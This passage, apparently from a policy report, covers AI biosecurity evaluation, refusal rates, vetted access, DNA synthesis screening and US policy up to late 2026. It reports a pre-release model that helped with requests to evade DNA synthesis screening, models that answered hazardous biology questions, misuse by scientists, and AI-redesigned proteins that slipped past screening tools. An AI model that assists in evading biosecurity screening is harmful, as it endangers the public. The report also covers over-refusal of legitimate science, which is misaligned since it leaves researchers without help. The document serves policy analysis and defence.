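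Anthropic's CB-1 level means that a model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the experts needed to create a new type. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 at the same level in September.

### What can a test score show?

In its overview of the working group with Concordia AI, NTI states that none of the usual tests measures biological risk directly. Even a model that gives expert-level answers on these tests may be of little help to a novice in a laboratory, as Active Site's trial suggested. Evidence that a model can diagnose failed experiments is more worrying, because such a model could help someone get past a step that would otherwise stop them.

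A low score can also be misleading, because the test may have been insensitive or the evaluators may not have got the best performance from the model.

Nobody can fully close the gap between test scores and real outcomes. Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times, in an article The Irish Times ran as *Artificial intelligence*, that "you can't test biology end to end" because nobody can run a trial in which someone builds a weapon. Developers must therefore decide how much doubt to accept. Anthropic treated its doubt about Claude Opus 4 as a reason for stricter protections, which is a sensible rule when a mistake could be catastrophic.

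The judgement is harder at the higher level. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but considered this much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on tests run by people. Such tests are difficult for outsiders to repeat. Anthropic also sets the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons among that summer's changes.

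### The working group on evaluation

NTI and Concordia AI launched the group in August 2026 with technical input from SecureBio. It brings together evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its main subject is why two evaluators can get different results from the same model. A score depends on settings such as how long the model may reason, which tools it has and which safeguards are on. For instance, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 per cent on the hazardous-knowledge test, 15 points below GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights, because Astra refused more questions. OpenAI also had to correct one of Astra's scores on a SecureBio test from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent, because Astra had been able to search the web, unlike the models it was compared with.

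NTI expects four initial products:

- a research agenda, including work on how test scores relate to the results of uplift studies;
- a taxonomy that separates what a test examines from what its result can establish;
- a template for reporting results, with fields for the model's settings, the procedure and the uncertainty;
- an exercise in which members use the same finding to decide on safeguards or release, to learn whether they disagree about the evidence, the threat or the acceptable risk.

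The group was only about two months old in late October 2026 and had not announced a finished product. NTI still described the group's outputs as future work.

Even a good template will have limited force, because reporting will be voluntary and the group will not test or certify models, audit companies or decide whether a model is safe to release. The exercise may be the most useful product, because it addresses what a developer should do with a bad result, which the 2023 report left open. SecureBio, the group's adviser, knows the subject well, but it also writes widely used tests and assesses models for developers, so the group may have to judge methods that SecureBio designed.

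### Testing before release

The recent test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows what early outside testing can achieve. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026, 22 days before the public release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, SecureBio asked the model for help in getting past DNA synthesis screening, to see whether the model itself would refuse. Earlier test versions of OpenAI's models had refused every such request, but this one refused only 2.1 per cent.

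SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests. Versions with the normal filters on had blocked every request, so the fault would not by itself have exposed the public. But someone may find a way around a filter, and a company may switch it off for trusted users, so the model's own refusals are a useful second barrier.

The results of tests run at launch also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of hazardous questions that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5 to about 80 per cent in a month. Users would not learn of this drop from a document published at launch.

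### Who gets fewer restrictions?

Strict filters also block honest scientists. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent many biology and chemistry questions to an older model, and researchers quickly complained, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. An August update cut mistaken blocks by about 85 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 per cent of SecureBio's harmless and borderline questions on 29 October and 56.7 per cent a week later, while still refusing almost all the hazardous ones. A developer can therefore reduce mistaken refusals without answering many more hazardous questions, though Opus 5.5 still refused a large share of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask.

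Vetted access is the companies' other answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run programmes that check users before giving them more advanced capabilities.

OpenAI requires an organisation to show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use for GPT-Rosalind-6 and control over who can use the model. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in an experiment or publication. A related programme, Rosalind Biodefense, funds access for teams that build tools such as early-warning systems. Academic, nonprofit and small commercial teams can apply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, and CEPI was among the first partners.

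Anthropic releases one model in two forms. The public form, Fable, has extra biology safeguards, and Mythos has fewer. R&D World reports that selected US organisations have begun receiving Mythos 5.1 through an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. A small laboratory in Lagos would not qualify under those terms, although Anthropic promised in *Made with Fable 5.1* to open enrolment for scientists soon.

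Google DeepMind's plans are less specific. The company "will look to provide" Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab with trusted access to its models, according to the announcement reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

Carter and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers who control a model could check whether users are legitimate. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first to people who defend computer networks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew on that experience when he argued for similar programmes in science.

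Vetting users is not enough without monitoring what they do with the model. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). If the company's own account is right, scientific training is not a reliable sign of good intent.

### What do Chinese and open-weight developers do?

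An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The best comparison of such models with closed ones is *BioTIER* (2026), in which Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues put 398 hazardous questions to 52 models from ten developers. They tested four leading models again in July 2026.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Refused, first run | Refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
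| Grok 4.20 | xAI | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B | OpenAI | Open | 47.1% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | Open | 33.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | Open | 5.6% | – |

GPT-oss 120B did best among the open-weight models and GLM 5.2 best among the Chinese ones. Models from Moonshot and a newer one from DeepSeek refused fewer than 30 per cent. The developers' nationality does not explain all of these differences, since models from Mistral, a French company, refused about 10 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4 series refused only 11 to 26 per cent.

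These figures overstate the difference in danger. Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive answer, even a wrong or incomplete one, as a failure to refuse. They would let verified researchers ask 149 of the 398 questions. The results also do not show what tests a developer ran before release.

One permissive model can still undo much of the effect of the others' restrictions. The least restrictive model in the comparison answered 379 of the 398 questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388.

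Releasing the weights also changes what each of NTI's requests can achieve:

| Request | After anyone can download the model |
|---|---|
| Testing and red-teaming before release | Still possible, and more important because the developer cannot recall the model |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Works only until a user removes it |
| Hazard reports | Can improve the next version, but not copies already downloaded |
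| Control over access | Lost |

Some interviewees in 2023 suggested controlling the computing power that developers need to train large models. Many others doubted this would help, because people had already found ways to adapt a large model on a laptop.

Chinese developers sometimes withhold their models' weights. Alibaba offered Qwen4-Max only through an API in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Alibaba can therefore filter requests to that model and cut off users, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

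## What did they propose for screening AI-designed DNA orders?

Synthesis screening still applies when someone has used an AI model with no safeguards. The forums wanted screening to catch dangerous designs that are unlike anything on record, and several wanted governments to require it.

### One order, step by step

The virologist at the public health institute is testing a vaccine and orders a gene for a surface protein from a dangerous virus. Her supplier screens orders with the Common Mechanism, a free program from IBBIS. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

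The program first compares the ordered sequence with a database of genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. It then looks for the closest match among all publicly known DNA and protein sequences. If that match comes from a virus on an international control list, the program flags the order. For bacteria and other nonviral organisms, the program also clears genes with a known harmless function, such as keeping the cell alive.

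The virologist's virus is on a control list, so an employee reviews her order. The company also checks the customer. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, this means confirming who she is, that her institution is legitimate and that her stated purpose is plausible. Her institute has published on this virus for years, so the company makes the gene, after getting an export licence if the law requires one. If she could not explain why she needed it, the company would refuse the order. Either way, it keeps a record that could help investigators later.

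The program clears the order from the chemist with the factory tank without human review, because the closest match to her enzyme comes from a harmless soil microbe.

Some orders are harder to classify because many genes in dangerous bacteria are neither known to cause disease nor known to be harmless. Wheeler and colleagues leave these orders to each company's judgement and say that no best practice exists, so two careful companies could treat the same order differently.

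### Why AI-designed sequences are harder to check

This method assumes that a dangerous sequence will look like one that scientists already know. Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so the number of possible chains with 75 links is:

20⁷⁵ ≈ 4 × 10⁹⁷

There are far more possible protein chains than atoms in the observable universe, which has about 10⁸⁰. Evolution has tried a tiny fraction of these chains, and AI tools can now propose working proteins very different from any it produced. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a redesigned toxin could act on the same target in the body as a natural one while sharing little of its sequence. Current screening software might treat it as a new, unremarkable sequence.

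Palya and Nelson (2026), in *ADAPT*, say screening for the exact sequences of known viruses is largely solved. They are more concerned about "paraphrased" proteins, which do the same job as a known protein but have a different sequence. The hardest case would be a protein that harms the body in a way nobody has seen before.

In a 2023 report for NTI, Carter and colleagues recommended that developers build AI tools to screen DNA by the function it might encode, as well as by its similarity to known sequences. Nobody had yet published a large test of how badly existing screening software would perform on AI-designed DNA.

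### The Microsoft study

Microsoft scientists ran that test. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they began the project in late 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins could get through screening, and a small group at the workshop agreed that the problem was real. The researchers then followed the cybersecurity practice of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. They worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and published in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

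The team used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. It used other software to estimate which variants would probably still work and sent the sequences to four developers of screening tools. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the tools failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences.

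The developers then repaired their software. Palya and Nelson give results for three of the four tools, counting only the variants the computer rated most likely to work.

| Screening tool | Flagged before the repair | Flagged after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest tool | 31% | 99% |
| Two other tools | More than 80% | 97–98% |

The differences between the tools before the repair matter as much as the average, because a customer's chance of being caught depended heavily on which software the company used. A company with weak software had little way of knowing it was weak.

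Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* states that in a first experiment, on a single toxin, most of the redesigned versions might have evaded screening. The larger test had more mixed results. Both were computer simulations, and nobody made the proteins to see whether they were toxic. Scientists have confirmed the function of only some proteins designed in this way, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. Some of the variants that the tools missed would therefore probably have been harmless.

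Microsoft says the repair has gone to DNA companies around the world. It does nothing, of course, at a company that does not screen.

### Who may see the data?

The study's data could help other researchers improve screening, but they could also help someone evade it. Microsoft asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that researchers could repeat the work, while others wanted much of it withheld.

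The researchers chose a managed access system run by IBBIS. They sorted the data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries up to the most sensitive software. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

Under the plan, IBBIS can release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently, which few university groups could afford.

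*Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. If other journals do the same, young scientists would have less reason to fear that restricting their data will keep them from publishing.

### Screening by predicted function

The repaired tools still depend largely on sequence similarity, so they could become less effective as design tools improve. Function-based screening would instead predict what a protein does and flag it if that function is harmful, whatever its sequence looks like.

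Abel and colleagues think this is possible because working proteins are rare. Fewer than one in 10¹¹ random sequences may manage even a simple task such as binding to another molecule. Those that do must fold into a suitable shape and have the right chemical groups in the right places. An AI model can learn these patterns from known proteins and look for them in unfamiliar ones.

Abel and colleagues suggest that screening software should try to confidently rule out one particular harmful function for a protein, rather than work out everything the protein does. A small model trained for that function would classify the protein as not having it, probably having it, or uncertain. A person would review the order in the last two cases.

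They would start with toxins that attack cells, because scientists have studied these for decades and governments already control many of them. They would then add the proteins that viruses use to enter cells, and leave more complicated functions, such as suppressing the immune system, until better data are available.

People who make and use screening tools support the proposal. Its authors include staff of IBBIS, Microsoft, Twist Bioscience and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of them, James Diggans of Twist, had reviewed NTI's 2023 report. So NTI's idea has informed supporters, though many of them would probably have reached it anyway.

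Some existing tools already include elements of function prediction, but Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that no tool based mainly on predicting function was ready for use. They also found that the repaired similarity-based tools held up well in further tests, so the need for function-based tools is real but not yet critical.

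Progress has been slow partly because most laboratory data on proteins come from natural proteins or close variants, so nobody knows how well the models will do on designs very different from natural proteins. Palya and Nelson add that prediction models do much worse on rare functions, including those that contribute to disease, than on common ones.

Experts also have to agree on which functions are harmful enough to flag. A gene that helps a bacterium survive inside a patient may also help a harmless relative survive in soil. Palya and Nelson propose a five-year programme, ADAPT, costing $65–80 million, probably with defence or intelligence funding. It would spend its first two years defining harmful functions and building a set of test sequences, and the rest mainly on tools. They would score each gene on several attributes, such as how necessary it is for causing disease and how strong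 the evidence is.

Abel and colleagues would rather start with a few well-understood targets and improve the definitions as they go. This seems the better plan for toxins, since regulators have already decided that many are dangerous. But if a tool for viruses and bacteria is built without an agreed definition, its users could end up mostly arguing about what it flagged.

Neither plan would reliably catch a protein that causes harm in an entirely new way. Palya and Nelson acknowledge that ADAPT's list could include a new harmful function only after someone had discovered it. The list would be sensitive, so both groups want tiered access to it.

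### Free software and a thin standard

IBBIS's free software, the Common Mechanism, is older than the forums on AI. A working group organised by NTI and the World Economic Forum proposed it in 2020, along with an international body to look after it. IBBIS opened in February 2024 as that body.

The software was designed to remove the usual reasons for not screening. Companies pay only for computing time, and they run the software on their own machines, so they don't have to send customers' confidential designs elsewhere. A company that already has a better database can use it with the software. Anyone can inspect the code, which matters to companies that distrust software linked to the US government.

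The basic version flags only sequences found in pathogens and toxins that regulators have listed, to keep false alarms low and win support in many countries. Wheeler and colleagues, who helped to develop it, accept that this covers only a fraction of the sequences someone could misuse. It is a minimum for companies that would otherwise not screen orders.

IBBIS has asked donors for between $206,000 and $420,500 for a year of development, a small budget for software meant to serve the whole world. ADAPT would cost at least $13 million a year, about 30 times the higher figure.

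The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also has a standard that sets requirements for companies that make genes and other double-stranded DNA, covering biosecurity as well as matters such as product quality (ISO, 2024). But Peresson (2025) notes in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* that the standard outlines the expected checks on sequences and customers with few details. IBBIS has been developing guidance to fill the gap. In June 2026 ISO registered a preliminary project for a separate document on screening requirements (ISO, 2026), which will probably take years to finish.

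Even when a company follows a screening standard, testing is needed to find out whether its screening works. NIST has been developing sets of test sequences for this purpose. An assessor runs the company's software on sequences whose correct classification is known, then counts the dangerous ones it missed and the harmless ones it flagged. Both counts are necessary because a program that flagged every order would miss no threats but would also flag every harmless order. Palya and Nelson want to add AI-designed sequences to NIST's set, which could reveal weaknesses like those Microsoft found, before anyone exploits them.

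### Benchtop machines

All of this applies only when the customer orders DNA from a company. When a lab makes DNA on its own benchtop synthesiser, no outside employee sees the sequence. Current machines make only short strands, but later ones might make whole genes.

According to Wheeler and colleagues, most manufacturers expect their machines to "phone home", sending each sequence to the manufacturer or a screening service and waiting for approval before making it. A person can then review doubtful cases, and the manufacturer can update the software centrally. It also means that confidential designs are sent outside the laboratory.

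The alternative is to put the screening software inside the machine. The designs would stay private, but the machine would have to screen them without human review, so its rules would need to be very clear. It could block every flagged sequence, and a scientist with a good reason could then order the DNA from a company or get a digital key to unlock that sequence. This would be a nuisance for the virologist, but tolerable if somebody issued keys promptly.

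### Should companies share what they see?

A company that refuses a suspicious customer usually has no way to warn its competitors, and the customer can try elsewhere. The shared records that RAND proposed would help companies warn each other.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle to sharing information. Wheeler and colleagues report that companies generally promise in their contracts not to tell third parties about a customer or the sequences ordered. Some consider this promise essential to their business, because a sequence may be a biotechnology firm's most valuable asset. Distrust between the United States and China makes sharing across borders even harder.

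Abel and colleagues suggest that companies report anonymised patterns in what their software flags. This would help developers improve the tools without exposing anyone's designs, but it would not warn another company about a particular customer.

The metadata from design tools that NTI's working group discussed in 2024 could also help a company judge a customer. NTI suggested adding a digital signature to make these records hard to forge. But a person with bad intentions could choose a tool that keeps no records, so a missing record could count as suspicious only once most honest scientists were supplying them.

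### What false alarms cost

Every flagged order takes up somebody's time. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how quickly this adds up.

Suppose a small company screens 20,000 sequences a year and a large one screens 2 million. Both use software with one model that detects one harmful function and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless sequences. Each false alarm takes half an hour to resolve.

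Now suppose both companies add models for 19 more functions, each with the same error rate. If the models make their mistakes independently, the share of harmless sequences that at least one model flags is:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences a year | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| False alarms with one model | 100 | 10,000 |
| Time to review them | 50 hours | 5,000 hours |
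| False alarms with 20 models | About 1,900 | About 190,000 |
| Time to review them | About 950 hours | About 95,000 hours |

With one model, the small company needs little more than a week of somebody's time. With 20, it needs more than half of a full-time employee's time, and that employee must understand both biology and software. The large company needs over 50 people, but it can spread the cost across far more sales and afford to improve its software.

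The work would also be dull. If one sequence in 100,000 came from someone with bad intentions, the small company would receive one such sequence every five years. Its reviewer would have dealt with about 9,500 false alarms in that time, and might well have stopped reading them carefully.

Palya and Nelson propose running the tests in sequence. Quick, cheap checks would resolve most orders, and only the rest would go to the slower models. If 5 per cent of the small company's orders reached the 20 models, false alarms would fall to about 95 a year. But the quick checks can safely clear only sequences that closely resemble something harmless. As more customers use AI to design proteins, more legitimate orders will look unfamiliar and go on to the slower tests.

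A small company could also save time by paying an outside screening service, if its customers allow it to share their designs, or by refusing every flagged order without investigating. Refusing every flagged order would be hard on scientists who study dangerous diseases.

### The case for a legal duty

NTI and Helena both called for mandatory screening in 2023, and some DNA companies now agree. Jason Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, argues in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that voluntary screening puts companies that screen at a disadvantage. They pay for the checks, delay some orders and turn away some customers. He wants a law with audits and penalties, and he supports a US bill on the subject.

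Gammack has a commercial interest, since his company already screens and a law requiring it would raise costs for less careful competitors. He may still be right, because a rule that applies to everyone is the usual remedy when responsible companies lose business to irresponsible ones.

A law could be useful even with imperfect compliance. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, by the US think tank IFP, estimates that about 80 per cent of commercial providers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. Screening at that level would work partly by deterring attackers, and depends on them not knowing which companies fail to screen.

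That condition creates a problem for voluntary schemes. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that IBBIS could award a seal of approval to companies that meet a basic standard. The seal would reward those companies, but it would also make it easier for someone avoiding screening to guess which other companies to try. A legal duty to screen avoids this problem within the country that adopts it, because it would apply to every company there.

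### The objections

Cost is the most common objection to screening. DNA keeps getting cheaper and companies receive more orders, so screening takes a growing share of the price of each order. Large companies can absorb this more easily, and might even welcome a rule that drives out small competitors. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) acknowledge this danger in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, but hope that public test standards and a competitive market in screening services will keep costs down. Free software also helps, though companies still have to pay people to review the results.

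A national law also cannot directly control a company abroad that has no customers in the country, but it can set conditions for selling there. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of world purchases. They think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign companies would change their practices to keep American customers. Some would have little to change, since the Chinese manufacturers BGI and Tsingke Biotech already belong to the IGSC, the industry group whose members agree to screen orders. Screening the remaining orders would still depend on other governments or on voluntary checks.

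Delay matters most to people who study pathogens, because their orders are the ones that software flags. A one-day review hardly matters for a gene that takes a week to arrive, but it can double the wait for a short strand. The delay could be much longer for a scientist at an institution the company has never heard of. Gammack concedes that judging a customer's legitimacy can be subjective, and wants objective standards that an auditor could check.

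A law that only required companies to compare orders with a fixed list could also go out of date, because companies could comply and still miss AI-designed threats. Mehta and Hopkins prefer rules based on what the software can detect. For instance, a law could require every company's software to pass a test that NIST or a similar body updates regularly, and let each company choose its method.

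## What has the United States adopted?

The US government has regulated synthetic DNA mostly through conditions on research funding. It funds much of the country's life-science research, so it can tell grant holders which suppliers to use, which gives suppliers that want their business a reason to screen orders. By November 2026, detailed rules covered federally funded science, but Congress had not extended them to anyone else. No federal law required AI developers to test their models for biological risk.

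*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening to a series of "reactive steps" that began after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. The measures since 2023 have been almost as piecemeal, although Presidents Biden and Trump, who disagreed about regulating AI, wanted much the same policy on DNA screening.

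### The October 2023 order on AI

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, placed one set of duties on AI companies and another on buyers of DNA.

A company training a sufficiently powerful model had to notify the Commerce Department and share its red-teaming results, including any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain. Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold was meant for biological design tools, though most university tools were still too small to reach it.

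The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order created a duty to report but gave officials no power to stop a release, however bad the reported results were.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a DNA screening framework. Agencies that fund the life sciences would then make compliance a condition of their grants, which the White House expected to create "powerful incentives", according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. A manufacturer with no federally funded customers could ignore the framework.

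### The April 2024 framework

OSTP published the framework on 29 April 2024, almost exactly on time. Anyone with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA or RNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. (ASPR is the preparedness office of the US health department.)

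According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, from 26 April 2025 suppliers had to publish a statement that they complied, screen sequences and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their data.

The framework also required suppliers' software to check stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, at first and stretches of 50 from October 2026. Suppliers had more than two years to prepare for the change. Three nucleotides specify one amino acid in a protein, so these lengths correspond to about 66 and 16 amino acids. Checking shorter stretches lets the software find smaller fragments of a dangerous gene, but a shorter stretch is also more likely to match something harmless by chance.

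The definition of a sequence of concern was due to widen at the same time. Until then, it covered sequences from government-regulated organisms and toxins. From 13 October 2026, according to guidance from Rutgers University, it would include any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it came from.

However, suppliers attested to their own compliance. Rutgers told its scientists to ask their funding agencies which companies had done so, and strongly recommended members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. A university has no practical way to test a supplier's software, so Rutgers relied on the voluntary industry group that the framework was supposed to improve on.

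### A revocation and a missed deadline

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, so AI companies no longer had to report their test results. The screening framework remained in effect because OSTP had issued it as a separate document, and the suppliers' duties began in April as planned.

Nine days later, on 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It dealt mainly with experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but it also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. New grant terms would let the government stop funding institutions that broke the rules. The order called for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal funding, including proposals for new laws where the government lacked the authority.

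The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 and recommended that every institution with federal research funding be required to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The requirement would be enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation. The plan also proposed a way for suppliers to share information about potentially malicious customers, and asked federal agencies to evaluate advanced AI models for national security risks, including biological ones. It listed intended policies and did not bind anyone outside the government.

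OSTP then missed its August 2025 deadline by 15 months. EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) had advised on how to assess screening and called for regular updates to the standards. Suppliers had to prepare for stricter rules due in October 2026 under a framework that the president had already ordered OSTP to revise or replace. Eleven days before the change, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on the wider definition. The White House replaced the framework about three weeks after the change was due.

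### Proposals for a law

The grant conditions could not bind private buyers, so supporters of universal screening turned to Congress. On 29 January 2026 Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules requiring gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. The department would also compile a list of potentially dangerous sequences, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026).

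The bill covers more than DNA orders. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a "sandbox" at NIST, the federal standards institute, where developers could test biosecurity tools and officials could learn what works before writing rules. According to Evans, Lim and Jeffery's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (2026), the White House would have 90 days to assess how the government oversees biological risks. It would then have to plan how to close gaps in that oversight and begin doing so within existing law.

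NTI endorsed the bill, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised it for setting standards that many leading American firms already meet.

The House was also considering a milder bill, H.R. 3029, which would have NIST research better technical standards and test the accuracy and reliability of screening (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents this as biosecurity "without regulation", since the standards would be voluntary. The bill is compatible with a legal duty to screen, because such a duty needs a standard to measure companies against, and that standard requires research.

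California's Assembly Bill 1864 proposed similar screening requirements within the state. Gammack, whose company makes DNA there, gives the bill credit but would prefer a single federal standard, because customers could avoid a state's rules by ordering from elsewhere. A California law could still have some effect beyond the state, since Twist Bioscience also has its headquarters there.

### The open letter of June 2026

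On 3 June 2026, the heads of four AI developers joined scientists, security experts, former White House officials and DNA manufacturers in a letter titled *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. They asked legislators to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them, and to require suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace an order later.

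Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed the letter, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, and the cryptographer Martin Hellman also signed. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, stressed in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that leaders of American DNA companies had signed too.

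The signatories argued that AI might "meaningfully erode" the lack of knowledge that has kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. They considered screening to be one of the most effective and least restrictive safeguards available, and asked Congress to act in its current session. NTI's July 2025 statement had given a similar warning without asking for any particular law.

The AI executives gave up little by signing, because the law they wanted would regulate another industry. The DNA companies' signatures are better evidence that the proposal is workable, because those companies would have to carry it out. But they may share Gammack's commercial interest in it.

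On 24 June, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, quoted the letter in his own letter to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, about the risks of AI and DNA synthesis (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). By then, OSTP's revised framework was more than ten months late.

A second screening bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced in the House on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. Neither it nor S. 3741 had become law by 12 November 2026, when NTI was aiming for enactment early in the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027, when any unfinished bill lapses and would have to be reintroduced. Mehta and Hopkins had named congressional gridlock as one of the main obstacles to a law, despite bipartisan support.

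### The November 2026 policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding, and the partners they pass money to, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

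To qualify, a supplier must:

- run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep its records for at least eight years.

The largest change from 2024 is that an outside body now checks companies' screening. NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers to see whether they catch the sequences they should. A common test could reveal differences like those Microsoft found between tools.

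The rules for benchtop machines are also stricter. The 2024 framework covered their sale. Under the new policy, a machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, and a laboratory may use it offline only in limited cases, under conditions that NIST has verified.

The government can cut off an offender's funding immediately and bar the offender from federal money for up to five years. Compliance also counts in payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so an institution that wrongly certifies its compliance could face a fraud case. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university that could lose all its grants has a strong reason to move the choice of supplier from individual laboratories to a central purchasing office.

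The duties begin in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in the journal *Science*. The last would therefore begin in October 2027.

Suppose the virologist at the public health institute has a federal grant. When she orders her surface-protein gene in late 2027, she must use an Adherent Supplier, which will keep the record until at least 2035. The screener will flag the gene because it comes from a dangerous virus. Verified screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report any concerns they can't resolve. If screeners must report every flagged order, scientists who study dangerous pathogens will often appear in these reports, and the authorities will need a quick way to clear legitimate orders. NIST still has to standardise the procedure.

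The chemist with the factory tank works for a private company that takes no federal money. She may buy her gene from anyone.

### What does the policy leave uncovered?

The largest gap is private buyers. The White House wants agencies to apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that nothing in the text makes this happen. A supplier that sells to both private customers and those the policy covers may find it simpler to screen everyone. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and is also the most likely choice for someone who intends harm. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* he hoped the policy would push companies to screen all their customers, and thought it would make misuse harder in any case.

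The policy also has limited force abroad. It affects foreign manufacturers only if they want to sell to American grant holders, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that most buyers are outside the United States.

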